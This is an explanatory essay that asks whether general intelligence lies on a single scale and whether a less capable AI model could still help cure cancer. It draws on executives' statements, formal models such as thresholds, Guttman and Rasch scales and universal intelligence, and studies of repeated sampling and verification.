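# Whether general intelligence is one-dimensional, and whether a less capable AI model could cure cancer

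## The claim that a less capable model cannot cure cancer

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have said for years that it could help to cure cancer, and both supporters and critics of rapid AI development now use this promise as a common example. Much of the discussion assumes that a cure would require a system that is smarter overall than the people who have tried and failed, or smarter than anything that now exists, which would mean that a less capable model cannot cure cancer.

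People seldom say outright that a less capable model cannot cure cancer. The claim is usually an unstated assumption behind a forecast, a plea for investment or an argument against slowing AI development. It assumes a one-dimensional view of intelligence, in which anyone who knows a mind's place on a single scale also knows, at least roughly, which tasks it can do. The competing, multidimensional view is that it takes several abilities to describe a mind, and that these can vary separately.

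### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program does well on examples. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. Because so much human work involves text, a single LLM can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question, though not equally well.

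Capability here means how well a system performs a given kind of task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same model may do much better with a search engine or an extra hour of computing. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. A system's capability profile is its set of scores, one for each ability or type of task.

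A less capable model is then one with a lower overall score than the system or people it is compared with. But a model with a lower overall score can still be better at a particular skill, and the ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose model A scores 90 on programming and 50 on chemistry, while model B scores 40 and 80. A has the higher average, 70 against 60, so B is the less capable model even though it is better at chemistry. If chemistry counts twice in the average, B has the higher overall score.

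Narrow AI does one kind of task. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. General AI handles a wide range of tasks. Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", but admits that the term is weakly defined. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best people at practically all intellectual work. The term "human level" suggests a single scale with human ability at one point, although ability varies enormously from person to person and from field to field.

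### What would count as a cure

The word "cancer" covers over 200 different diseases, as Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out in August 2026, and they affect different combinations of cell types and body parts. There is also no single test of a cure. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) raised two possibilities: that the disease can no longer come back, or that after five years the survivors' prospects look the same as everyone else's. Epidemiologists use something like the second test, and by that standard better screening alone could make a lot of progress. Nearly all patients with breast cancer live at least five years if doctors catch it before it spreads, compared with roughly a third once it has spread.

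It is more useful to take "curing cancer" to mean *finding treatments that work in patients where none exist* than to include early detection. Cures in this sense can come one disease at a time, so a system might help to cure some cancers and make no progress on the rest. A program that spots tumours early would do great good by saving many people without a new drug, but most people don't take the promise of a cure to mean that, and counting it would make the claim about less capable models too easy to refute.

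Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people do it. His disagreement with those who say AI could cure cancer is partly about wording. Models don't treat patients themselves, but it seems fair to credit a model with a treatment if people would not have found it without the model, or not for a long time.

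### The claim as a comparison with people

One reading of the claim is that a model that ranks below people cannot cure cancer because people have not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said something close to that premise. In an interview that the political blog Hot Air (2026) excerpted in February, he recalled studying proteins and feeling that the subject was "too complicated for humans". Fortune (2025) had earlier reported his view that such problems were "beyond human scale" and that only AI could tackle them.

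Amodei did not say or imply that a model below human level would be useless. A problem can be beyond human scale because it has too many parts for anyone to keep track of. Solving it may then require memory, speed and the ability to work without tiring, all of which computers had in abundance long before anyone called them intelligent.

The comparison also confuses two meanings of "people". The medical profession as a whole has so far failed to cure cancer, but we normally rank a model against one person. A model no better than a single good researcher could still change the outcome if its owner ran a million copies of it, or if it was good at one step of the work that researchers do badly. The failure of human medicine to date is therefore evidence that the problem is hard, but much weaker evidence about how clever any one participant has to be.

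### The claim as a threshold

Another version of the claim that does not refer to people is that no system below some level of general intelligence can find a cure, and that only very advanced AI will reach that level. Transformer attributed this assumption to the leading developers as a group, writing that they are racing to build self-improving models because they believe a problem as hard as cancer needs superintelligence.

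The best-known remark of this kind is from September 2025, when Altman wrote in a post called *Abundant Intelligence*, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Compute is processing power, measured here by the electricity the data centres draw. Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The figure matches the scale of a plan to deploy AI systems that OpenAI announced with the chipmaker Nvidia that same month.

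Put beside another of his posts, from February 2025, the remark does look like a threshold claim. There Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it:

*I* ≈ log *R*

Each tenfold increase in resources *R* then adds the same amount to intelligence *I*. If a cure needs intelligence *I\**, it needs resources of about 10 to the power *I\** (taking logarithms to base ten), and one can ask how many gigawatts that is.

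But the September post fits a second interpretation at least as well, in which the ten gigawatts provide many hours of research by systems that need not be unusually clever. Altman supposed that the same ten gigawatts could instead provide a tutor for every student on earth, and that a shortage of compute would force a choice between curing cancer and tutoring. Such a choice implies a limited quantity of work, because a given level of intelligence could be applied to both. Altman's February post also gives a reason to doubt the single scale, since he expected future software agents to be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others".

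In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out the benefits he expected from "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is a high bar for capability, but he rejected the idea that such a system would solve every scientific problem almost at once. Demsas takes him to be relying on models that train better models until one can solve everything, which seems to me too strong a reading of that passage.

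 The Hot Air writer drew nearly the opposite lesson from the February interview, namely that large medical gains would not require superintelligence at all.

Other AI executives who talk about curing cancer have no such threshold in mind. By Demsas's account, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means specialised tools like AlphaFold that speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has publicised the story of a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine. ChatGPT helped the man find the right people, machines and techniques, but did not make the vaccine. One dog is not evidence of a cure, but the example shows that executives who promise one sometimes assume little general superiority in the AI.

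AI has not yet cured cancer. On 15 August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché which most people think deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He accepted as fair the criticism that companies including his own "haven't yet delivered" (post reproduced at length in Willison, 2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) noted that his company, Anthropic, was then preparing to sell shares to the public. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by November Amodei was telling prospective investors that cancer would be a relic of the past in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that this was impossible.

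The admission does little to settle whether a threshold exists. Believers can answer that current models are still below it, while sceptics can answer that nobody has given a reason to think crossing it would be enough to cure cancer. Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, goes further and asks whether intelligence is the fundamental barrier.

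### The claim as a trade-off

The threshold matters politically because, if only very advanced AI can cure cancer, holding AI below that level seems to mean giving up the cure, or at least delaying it. This is the core of the "costs of caution" argument, which took shape in 2023 in response to calls for a moratorium on AI development.

The argument is roughly that sufficiently good medicine could prevent nearly all of the approximately 150,000 deaths that occur every day, but the world has only tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. Once AI can do everything they do, computers could run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them, more than a thousand times the present effort. On this view, someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should expect a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving. Critics answer that clinical trials would still take time. Defenders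 reply that a few years of trials hardly matter if the date moves from 2200 to 2040.

Some proponents of this argument accept that delay would cause deaths but still favour going slower, because they think the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe is worse. The investor Marc Andreessen argued instead in 2023 that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he called a form of murder. Amodei's sense of urgency is personal, because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate, Fortune reported, rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years.

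How many deaths a pause in AI development would cause depends heavily on how capable a model must be to help cure cancer. Transformer put cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, or nearly ten million a year. If we assume, very crudely, that a one-year pause on the most advanced models would delay a complete cure by a year, the pause would lead to nearly ten million deaths. If there is only a one in ten chance that the cure depends on those models, the expected toll is nearer one million. That is still terrible, but it is a much smaller toll to weigh against the risks, and the difference comes entirely from a judgement about what less advanced systems can do. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez takes the optimistic view that a halt to more powerful models would leave the existing ones in use, and that those alone could still transform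 science and medicine.

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. By 35, she had already had her ovaries removed. Yet in her 2026 Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she hoped that superhuman AI would be delayed and wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure."

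Part of her reason is that she doubts the cure is close. Chess programs can generate endless data by playing themselves, whereas cancer data come from slow experiments and from patients, on whom researchers may not experiment freely. She also thinks researchers are not yet making full use of the AI they have. But she does not claim that waiting has no downside. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and she would cheer for more powerful systems if curing cancer were all they did. Their effect on everything else decides the matter for her, and she thinks institutions are unprepared for it.

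### Two mistakes that a single scale invites

Someone who ranks all systems on one scale may rule out a specialised model because it is weaker overall. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation or write a program, and it would come near the bottom on any broad test of intelligence. Yet it predicts protein structures accurately enough to have earned its makers a share of a Nobel Prize. Predicting protein structures is not the same as curing a disease, and Pierson notes that AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development. But its accuracy shows that a low overall rank is a poor reason to dismiss a system without considering the task.

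Pierson's essay also gives an example involving general models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it temporarily blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions because it feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons. During the block, the new model was far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. The example provides little evidence about how a model's abilities are related, because the cause was a deliberate restriction rather than a gap in what the model had learned. But a cancer laboratory choosing a model at that time would have been wrong to pick the one with the highest overall score.

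The opposite mistake is to expect too much of a model that matches people on average. An average over many tasks can hide a serious weakness in the task that matters, as with model A and its chemistry. An average over people is an even lower bar, because the average person cannot design a drug. David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, has complained, as quoted by Marcus, that AI models are not particularly good at biology or chemistry questions when simply asked to solve them. That is one executive's impression, and models change quickly. The programmer Glyph (2025) makes a point in *A Bigger Database* that should stay true for longer: anyone who wants a computer system to do a particular thing has to hire experts in that thing, both to design the system and to check that it works.

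## The argument and the ordering it assumes

The claim that a model below human level cannot cure cancer, because people have not cured it, depends on five premises:

1. Every mind has a place on a single scale of general intelligence.
2. A mind higher on the scale can do whatever a lower one can do.
3. People have not cured cancer.
4. The model ranks below people.
5. Nothing else, such as speed, numbers or tools, makes up for the model's lower rank.

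The argument is by contradiction. If the model could cure cancer, people could too, because they rank above it. But people have not cured cancer, so the model cannot.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the first premise the linear model of intelligence and reject it. They point out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" also sometimes rely on it, since a graph of intelligence against time makes sense only if levels of intelligence can be ordered along the vertical axis.

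### From "have not" to "cannot"

Even if we accept the scale, the argument has a gap. Its third premise is that people *have not* cured cancer, but it requires that they *cannot*. Doctors keep learning to treat illnesses their predecessors could not, and nobody attributes this to doctors becoming more intelligent. When the cure rate for the illness that killed Amodei's father rose sharply within a few years, researchers knew more but were presumably about as intelligent as before.

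A more modest version of the argument avoids the problem. People have worked seriously on cancer for decades, so a system that is worse than them at everything and puts in no more effort will probably not do better. This inference is sensible, but a low overall score doesn't establish that a system is worse at everything or that it will put in no more effort.

### What a single scale implies

A tie-free ranking of all minds is a total order. Of any two minds, one ranks above the other, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains, for rankings of preferences, that any total order on a finite set can be represented by giving each item one number, with larger numbers for higher items. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 2 and 900.

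An order has no consequences for tasks by itself. One could rank every mind by the date it came into existence. The second premise supplies the link to tasks, and the simplest exact way to combine it with the first is to give each mind a number *g* and each task a difficulty *d*:

a mind can do a task if and only if *g* ≥ *d*

Social scientists call this pattern a Guttman scale. Van Schuur (2003) illustrates it in *Mokken Scale Analysis* with made-up data on a hundred people and six political activities, from voting for sheriff to running for office. Anyone who does one activity also does every more common one. Six yes-or-no answers could form 64 patterns, but only seven appear in the data.

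This is a very strong requirement for minds and tasks because it forbids crossovers. If mind A can do task 1 and mind B can do task 2, then either A can also do task 2 or B can also do task 1. Mathematicians call a table of minds and tasks with this property a Ferrers relation. A chatbot that can draft contracts but not predict protein structures violates it when compared with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures but can't draft contracts. *On the Lattice of Conceptual Measurements* (2020) explains how to count dimensions using Ferrers relations. Here, the number of dimensions is the smallest number of scales needed so that a mind can do a task exactly when it meets the task's requirement on every scale.

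The rough version of the one-dimensional view, on which crossovers exist but seldom matter, is therefore the one worth testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lends it some support, reporting that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well, even though two models can swap places between tasks such as coding and working with images. A commenter on the forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would be accurate enough to show the trend. But a forecast about almost everything leaves room for exceptions, and cancer biology could be one, with AI surpassing people there earlier or later than in most other areas.

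There is also a softer form of the single scale, in which a higher *g* makes success more likely instead of guaranteeing it. In the Rasch model, which van Schuur presents as a relative of the Guttman scale, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*g* − *d*)))

When *g* equals *d*, the chance is 50%. The constant *α* sets how sharply the chance rises around that point, and as *α* grows without limit, the curve approaches the all-or-nothing step of the Guttman scale. With *α* at 1, a mind 4.6 units below the difficulty of a task still has about a 1% chance at it. Anyone who accepts this softer version of a single scale therefore can't claim that a lower mind is unable to do a task, only that it is less likely to succeed on a given try. How much that matters depends on how many tries it gets.

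### Two rules for tasks that need several abilities

Most tasks require more than one ability. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) found that every benchmark it examined drew on a mixture of abilities, and that the mixture was especially broad for two programming tests. The argument depends on how these abilities combine.

Under a threshold rule, a system can do a task only if every ability reaches its own minimum:

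*a*₁ ≥ *t*₁ and *a*₂ ≥ *t*₂ and so on for each ability

Under a weighted-sum rule, the abilities go into a common pot, and only the total has to be high enough:

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … ≥ *c*

Here the *a*'s are the system's abilities, the *t*'s are the minimums, the *w*'s are the weights and *c* is the total the task requires.

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) illustrates the threshold rule with the equation *x*/5 + 3/10 = 2*x*. A student needs to handle fractions and rearrange equations, and even great skill at rearranging does not help someone who cannot add fifths and tenths. Summing the skills is more plausible where one can substitute for another, as when a chemist with a poor memory is quick at looking things up.

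The weighted sum is multidimensional only if the weights change from task to task. If every task has the same weights, the sum is one fixed number per system, which is *g*, and *c* is the difficulty *d*.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these rules on eleven fairly small language models. Each model was given 1,040 planning problems, which require reasoning about which actions lead from a starting state to a goal. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with scratch files for keeping track of a search. Even after a penalty for its extra complexity, a softened threshold rule with two abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. This rule gives each ability its own chance of success and multiplies the chances together. One ability was judging individual actions and their immediate effects,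 and the other was working out which states are reachable at all. Bigger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second.

This result is decent evidence against a single scale for planning, though the margin was small. The two-ability rule correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back for testing, against 84.7% for the single scale. The result is much weaker evidence against the weighted sum. Huang and colleagues tested a version that adds up a model's abilities with equal weights on every problem. This gives one number per model, so it was bound to perform about as well as the single scale. A sum whose weights vary with the problem might have done better.

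The choice of rule hardly matters for most test-takers. Tamano and colleagues cite earlier work in which both rules gave very similar estimates on average, particularly when the skills correlated strongly. The choice matters more for people who are strong in one skill and weak in another. If their success depends on thresholds but the examiner assumes a sum, the examiner will underestimate the stronger skill, because each failure that the weak skill causes lowers the estimates of both. A specialised AI system has this sort of profile, so scoring it by a sum could make it look worse than it is, even at its speciality.

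### A worked example

Suppose that finding a certain treatment requires a score of at least 6 in reasoning, 8 in biology and 5 in experimental skill, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers and the systems in the table are invented.

| System | Reasoning | Biology | Experiment | Average | Reaches every threshold? | Averages at least 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8.0 | No | Yes |
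| Specialist | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 | Yes | No |
| Tool | 2 | 9 | 0 | 3.7 | No | No |
| Generalist with tool | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 | Yes | Yes |

Under the threshold rule, the generalist fails because it is one point short in biology, and its surplus in the other columns doesn't help. The specialist succeeds because it meets every threshold, even though it exceeds none. Someone who chose between them by their averages would pick the generalist, which cannot do the job.

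A different set of weights could put the specialist ahead, but it would have to be an unusual one, with more than three-quarters of the weight on biology. The generalist leads by 3 points on reasoning and 3 on experiment and trails by 1 on biology. If biology gets a share *w* of the total weight and the other two abilities split the rest in any proportion, the generalist's lead in the weighted average is 3(1 − *w*) − *w*, or 3 − 4*w*.

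D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) argue in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that words like "healthier" are often vague because there are several acceptable ways to combine the underlying dimensions, and these can disagree about who is healthier. "More intelligent" looks like another such word. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that for any formula that reduces general intelligence to a single score, another formula that is about equally plausible gives a very different score. The example does not rely on such disagreements. Hardly anybody would accept a measure of general intelligence that gave biology more than three-quarters of the weight, so the generalist is clearly the more intelligent system overall, and it still fails.

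The result depends on the threshold rule. If the task instead required an average of at least 7, the generalist would succeed with 8 and the specialist would fail with 6.3, as the one-dimensional view predicts. A defender of that view can therefore accept that minds have many abilities and dispute only how they combine. For cancer, the dispute is over whether excellent reasoning can make up for a shortfall in biology, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

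### When a lower rank does settle the matter

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) uses this definition to compare language models on accuracy and efficiency together. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proves that dominance is a strict partial order, meaning that no system dominates itself and, if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Unlike a total order, it can leave two systems unranked. The generalist, the specialist and the tool are an extreme case because none of them dominates another.

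If people dominate the model, meaning they score at least as high on every ability, the argument works without a single scale. People would reach every threshold for curing cancer that the model reaches. The same holds if curing cancer instead requires a high enough weighted sum of abilities, as long as no weight is negative. So if people cannot cure cancer with a given amount of effort and a given set of tools, neither can the model with the same effort and tools.

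The argument therefore needs dominance, meaning that the more capable mind is better at everything. The one-dimensional view guarantees this, because it leaves only one ability to compare. But a model that is "below human level" only on average could still be better than humans at some things, so its lower average does not rule out a cure.

Showing dominance is harder than showing a lower average, and it gets harder as the list of abilities gets more detailed. People might dominate a model on "biology" as a whole while the model is better at predicting which mutations make a protein misfold. The comparison also has to be fair. *Beyond Leaderboards* treats rankings as meaningful only among measurements from the same context, so we learn little about dominance by comparing the score of a model that has a search engine with the score of a doctor who doesn't. Real AI systems tend to have uneven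 abilities, so people are unlikely to dominate them on any detailed list.

Three researchers might score (9, 5, 5), (5, 9, 5) and (5, 5, 9) in the three abilities of the example, while a model scores (7, 8, 6). For each ability, one researcher beats the model. But the model meets the requirement of (6, 8, 5), and no researcher does alone. The first two researchers could meet it together if they met and worked well as a team. So a model can be worse at every ability than the best person at that ability and still be the first to find something, because it has enough of each.

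### Speed and number of copies

The fifth premise, that nothing makes up for lower rank, is the easiest to forget, because when we compare two people we usually take for granted that each has one body and the same number of hours in the day. Software has no such limits. If a system has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is

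1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A hundred tries with a 1% chance each succeed at least once 63% of the time. Ten thousand tries with a 0.1% chance each do so more than 99.99% of the time. When the chance per try, *p*, is small, the chance of at least one success depends mostly on *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of tries. A system with a tenth of a person's chance per try can therefore match that person by trying ten times as often. But many people are also trying, so a model with a lower chance per try needs more tries than the whole profession to match it.

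Results with older language models show that the effect is real. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one try at each, and 56% with 250 tries. The best system of the time, which combined stronger models, fixed 43% with one try. The weaker model therefore beat the best result anyone had achieved, which is the comparison that matters here, though the stronger system might well have pulled ahead again with 250 tries of its own.

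The formula applies only if the tries are independent, each has some chance of success, and recognising a success takes few resources.

Attempts are often not independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied a small language model that solves a typical problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, because the two models Iyengar compared tend to fail on the same problems (their solve rates correlate at 0.80).

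A "1% chance of curing cancer" could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, in which case making a hundred attempts makes a cure much more likely. It could also mean that there is a 1% chance that the model is capable of finding a cure at all, in which case the hundredth attempt adds almost nothing to the first. A million copies of one model share their training and therefore most of their blind spots, whereas human researchers have more varied training.

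Repeated tries help only if each one has some chance of success, so it matters whether the single scale is hard or soft. If a task has a sharp threshold, a model below it has no chance, however many times it tries. Brown and colleagues found both kinds of case in Pythia, a family of early language models. One of the smallest solved 0.27% of mathematics problems with one try and 57% with 10,000. On programming contests, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 tries, which Brown and colleagues suspect is because Pythia had seen too little code in training. Many tries can therefore make up for low skill, but they do little for a system that lacks the skill altogether.

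Generating many answers helps only if someone can recognise a correct one. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues increased the number of tries per problem from 100 to 10,000, which raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tested two common automatic methods for picking a final answer. With the method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

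Iyengar gives a formula for the ceiling. Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability *τ* and wrong ones with probability *f*, and the system hands in one of the accepted answers at random. However many tries it makes, its chance of handing in a right one never exceeds

*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a checker for the same hundred tries, each with a 1% chance of being right, accepts every right answer and only one wrong answer in twenty. Because wrong answers are so much more common, the chance of picking a right answer is limited to about 17%, well below the 63% chance that at least one of the hundred is right. That limit stays the same however many tries are made, though a better checker would raise it.

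This is likely to be the condition that fails in medicine. Kelsey Piper, who debated the subject with Demsas, is optimistic about AI in general but sceptical about it in cancer research. According to Demsas, her reason is that language models are good at tasks where someone can verify the answer, and curing cancer is full of tasks where nobody easily can. Testing a candidate drug requires slow, expensive trials in patients, whereas a program can be tested in seconds.

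The same obstacle limits the benefit of speed. A model that reads and reasons a hundred times faster than a person saves a lot of time on reading and reasoning, but it still has to wait for a cell culture to grow. *Why there is no AGI* quotes Amodei himself as saying that "the speed of the outside world" holds back even very capable intelligence. That limit applies to brilliant systems as well as mediocre ones, so it narrows both the advantage of speed and the advantage of high rank.

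### Tools and teams

In the worked example, neither the generalist nor the tool can find the treatment alone, but together they can, because the pair can use whichever partner is better at each ability. The tool has by far the lowest average in the table, so ranking the systems by average and discarding the lowest would remove a system needed to find the treatment.

Small real cases of this are common. A commenter on the forum post about intelligence graphs wrote that ChatGPT could not accurately work out the results of JavaScript programs until it had Node.js, software that runs them but that nobody would call intelligent.

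The missing partner may also be a person, as with the man who treated his dog's cancer with help from both ChatGPT and specialists. Marcus, who is sceptical of the larger promises about AI and medicine, expects AI's greatest near-term contributions to come from giving people better tools. If he is right, we should compare people who have the model with people who don't. A model that ranks below people on average can easily help them do better than they would without it. It can do so even if people dominate it on every ability, for instance by taking over dull work that they do well but slowly.

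Adding up partners in this way optimistically assumes that nothing goes wrong between them. The generalist has to identify when it needs the tool and put its question in a form the tool can handle. *STaD* (2026) describes a related weakness within single language models, where a skill that works in isolation can fail when a problem also requires other skills. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the models most often got stuck translating the words into mathematics, before any of the harder steps. The generalist must also judge the tool's answer, and a system that scores 7 for biology may lack the knowledge to detect when a tool that scores 9 is wrong.

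## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale in principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom clearly puts intelligence on a single scale in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote and argue against. He describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline, roughly reaches it, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and may eventually far exceed that. He placed the AI of 2014 below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability".

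Bostrom points out that particular skills don't follow this order, since bats interpret sonar better than people do and calculators beat us at arithmetic. His scale is for general intelligence, roughly the breadth of ability that would let a machine stand in for people in every area. People disagree about whether any such quantity exists, and about what having more of it would imply for a particular task, such as finding a cancer drug.

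### One number for every possible agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define such a quantity for any agent whatever. They started from a summary of earlier definitions, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with new observations and a numerical reward, as a game of chess does. The reward stands in for the goal, so an agent does well by collecting as much of it as possible. Their formula is

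Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

Here *π* is the agent and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

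Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The weighting is supposed to reward agents, on average, for expecting the simpler pattern.

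Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and a complex one that takes 10, with weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.6 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one. A's weighted total is 0.075 and B's is about 0.063, so A ranks higher even though it fails completely in the complex environment and B does perfectly there.

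Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low on their scale, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher. They think this is the right result for a measure of *general* intelligence, and it probably is. But the scale then supports only the first premise of the argument about cancer, that every mind has a place on it, and contradicts the second, that a higher mind can do whatever a lower one can. An environment that rewards curing cancer would presumably take a long program to describe, so success there would hardly affect the score.

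### Rival formulas

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence in nearly the same way, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they conclude that any single number for it will be arbitrary. To produce one, somebody has to list the types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure performance and choose a rule for combining the results. It is unclear, for example, whether the list should include vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and leaving vision out would omit a large part of most people's thinking, but it is unclear why it should belong to the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. The combining rule could be a plain sum, or it could lower the total sharply for a serious weakness. Because nothing requires any particular choice, they expect every formula to have an equally plausible alternative.

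A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so such rivals are a problem for the single scale only if they put minds in different orders, which they easily can. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, describes three hypothetical minds with scores for social, spatial and scientific ability of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). The post multiplies each mind's scores to get its power, which puts (100, 5, 5) on top, as does a simple average. Ranking by the middle score puts (20, 20, 5) on top, and ranking by the lowest score puts (10, 10, 10) on top.

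Part of this objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers every environment a program can describe, so nobody has to draw up a list of tasks. But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, strictly, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Switching machines changes the lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking. In the two-environment example, if another machine needed only 6 bits for the complex environment and still needed 3 for the simple one, B would score about 0.078 and overtake A. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem and had no elegant way to remove it, but they expected it to have little effect on highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

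The preference for simplicity is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems reasonable, because a rule for choosing between explanations doesn't obviously determine how much success in each environment should matter. Legg and Veness (2011) also note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that one can only approach the exact score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

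Using people as the standard does not make the choices less arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard should be humans rather than apes, which are bad at spelling but presumably also have general intelligence. People learn languages easily, but they read slowly and can keep very little in mind at once, so a test built around human strengths will favor them. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning programs.

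### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes some AI systems as "savants", meaning that they exceed people in at least one ability and fall well short in others. Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which she thought surpassed people in several ways but struggled with things like counting. To become indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary tasks, they would have to get worse at what they do best. AI might therefore become superhuman in many respects without ever going through a humanlike stage, and people waiting for that stage as a warning could fail to notice.

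Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that an uneven profile of abilities is compatible with a single scale of intelligence. Hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarters mark, and a savant's strengths and weaknesses could similarly balance out at human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale because intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

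They call a mind a "strange intelligence" if its pattern of abilities is unlike the typical human pattern. A stranger mind is less like ours, but not necessarily more or less intelligent. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and AI is stranger still, because it did not evolve and its internal structure is quite different. They expect AI systems to combine real insight with mistakes that few people would make.

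Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, but the program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments in which such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. They use this as evidence against critics who took the errors as proof that the program never grasped what it was labelling. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

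They conclude that a single result, whether an absurd failure or a brilliant performance on, for instance, an IQ test, is poor evidence of overall ability. This is sensible as long as it applies only to *overall* ability. When a model misreads tumour scans, that is evidence about its ability to read them, and if a treatment depends on that step, the mistake matters even if it came from a strange kind of mind.

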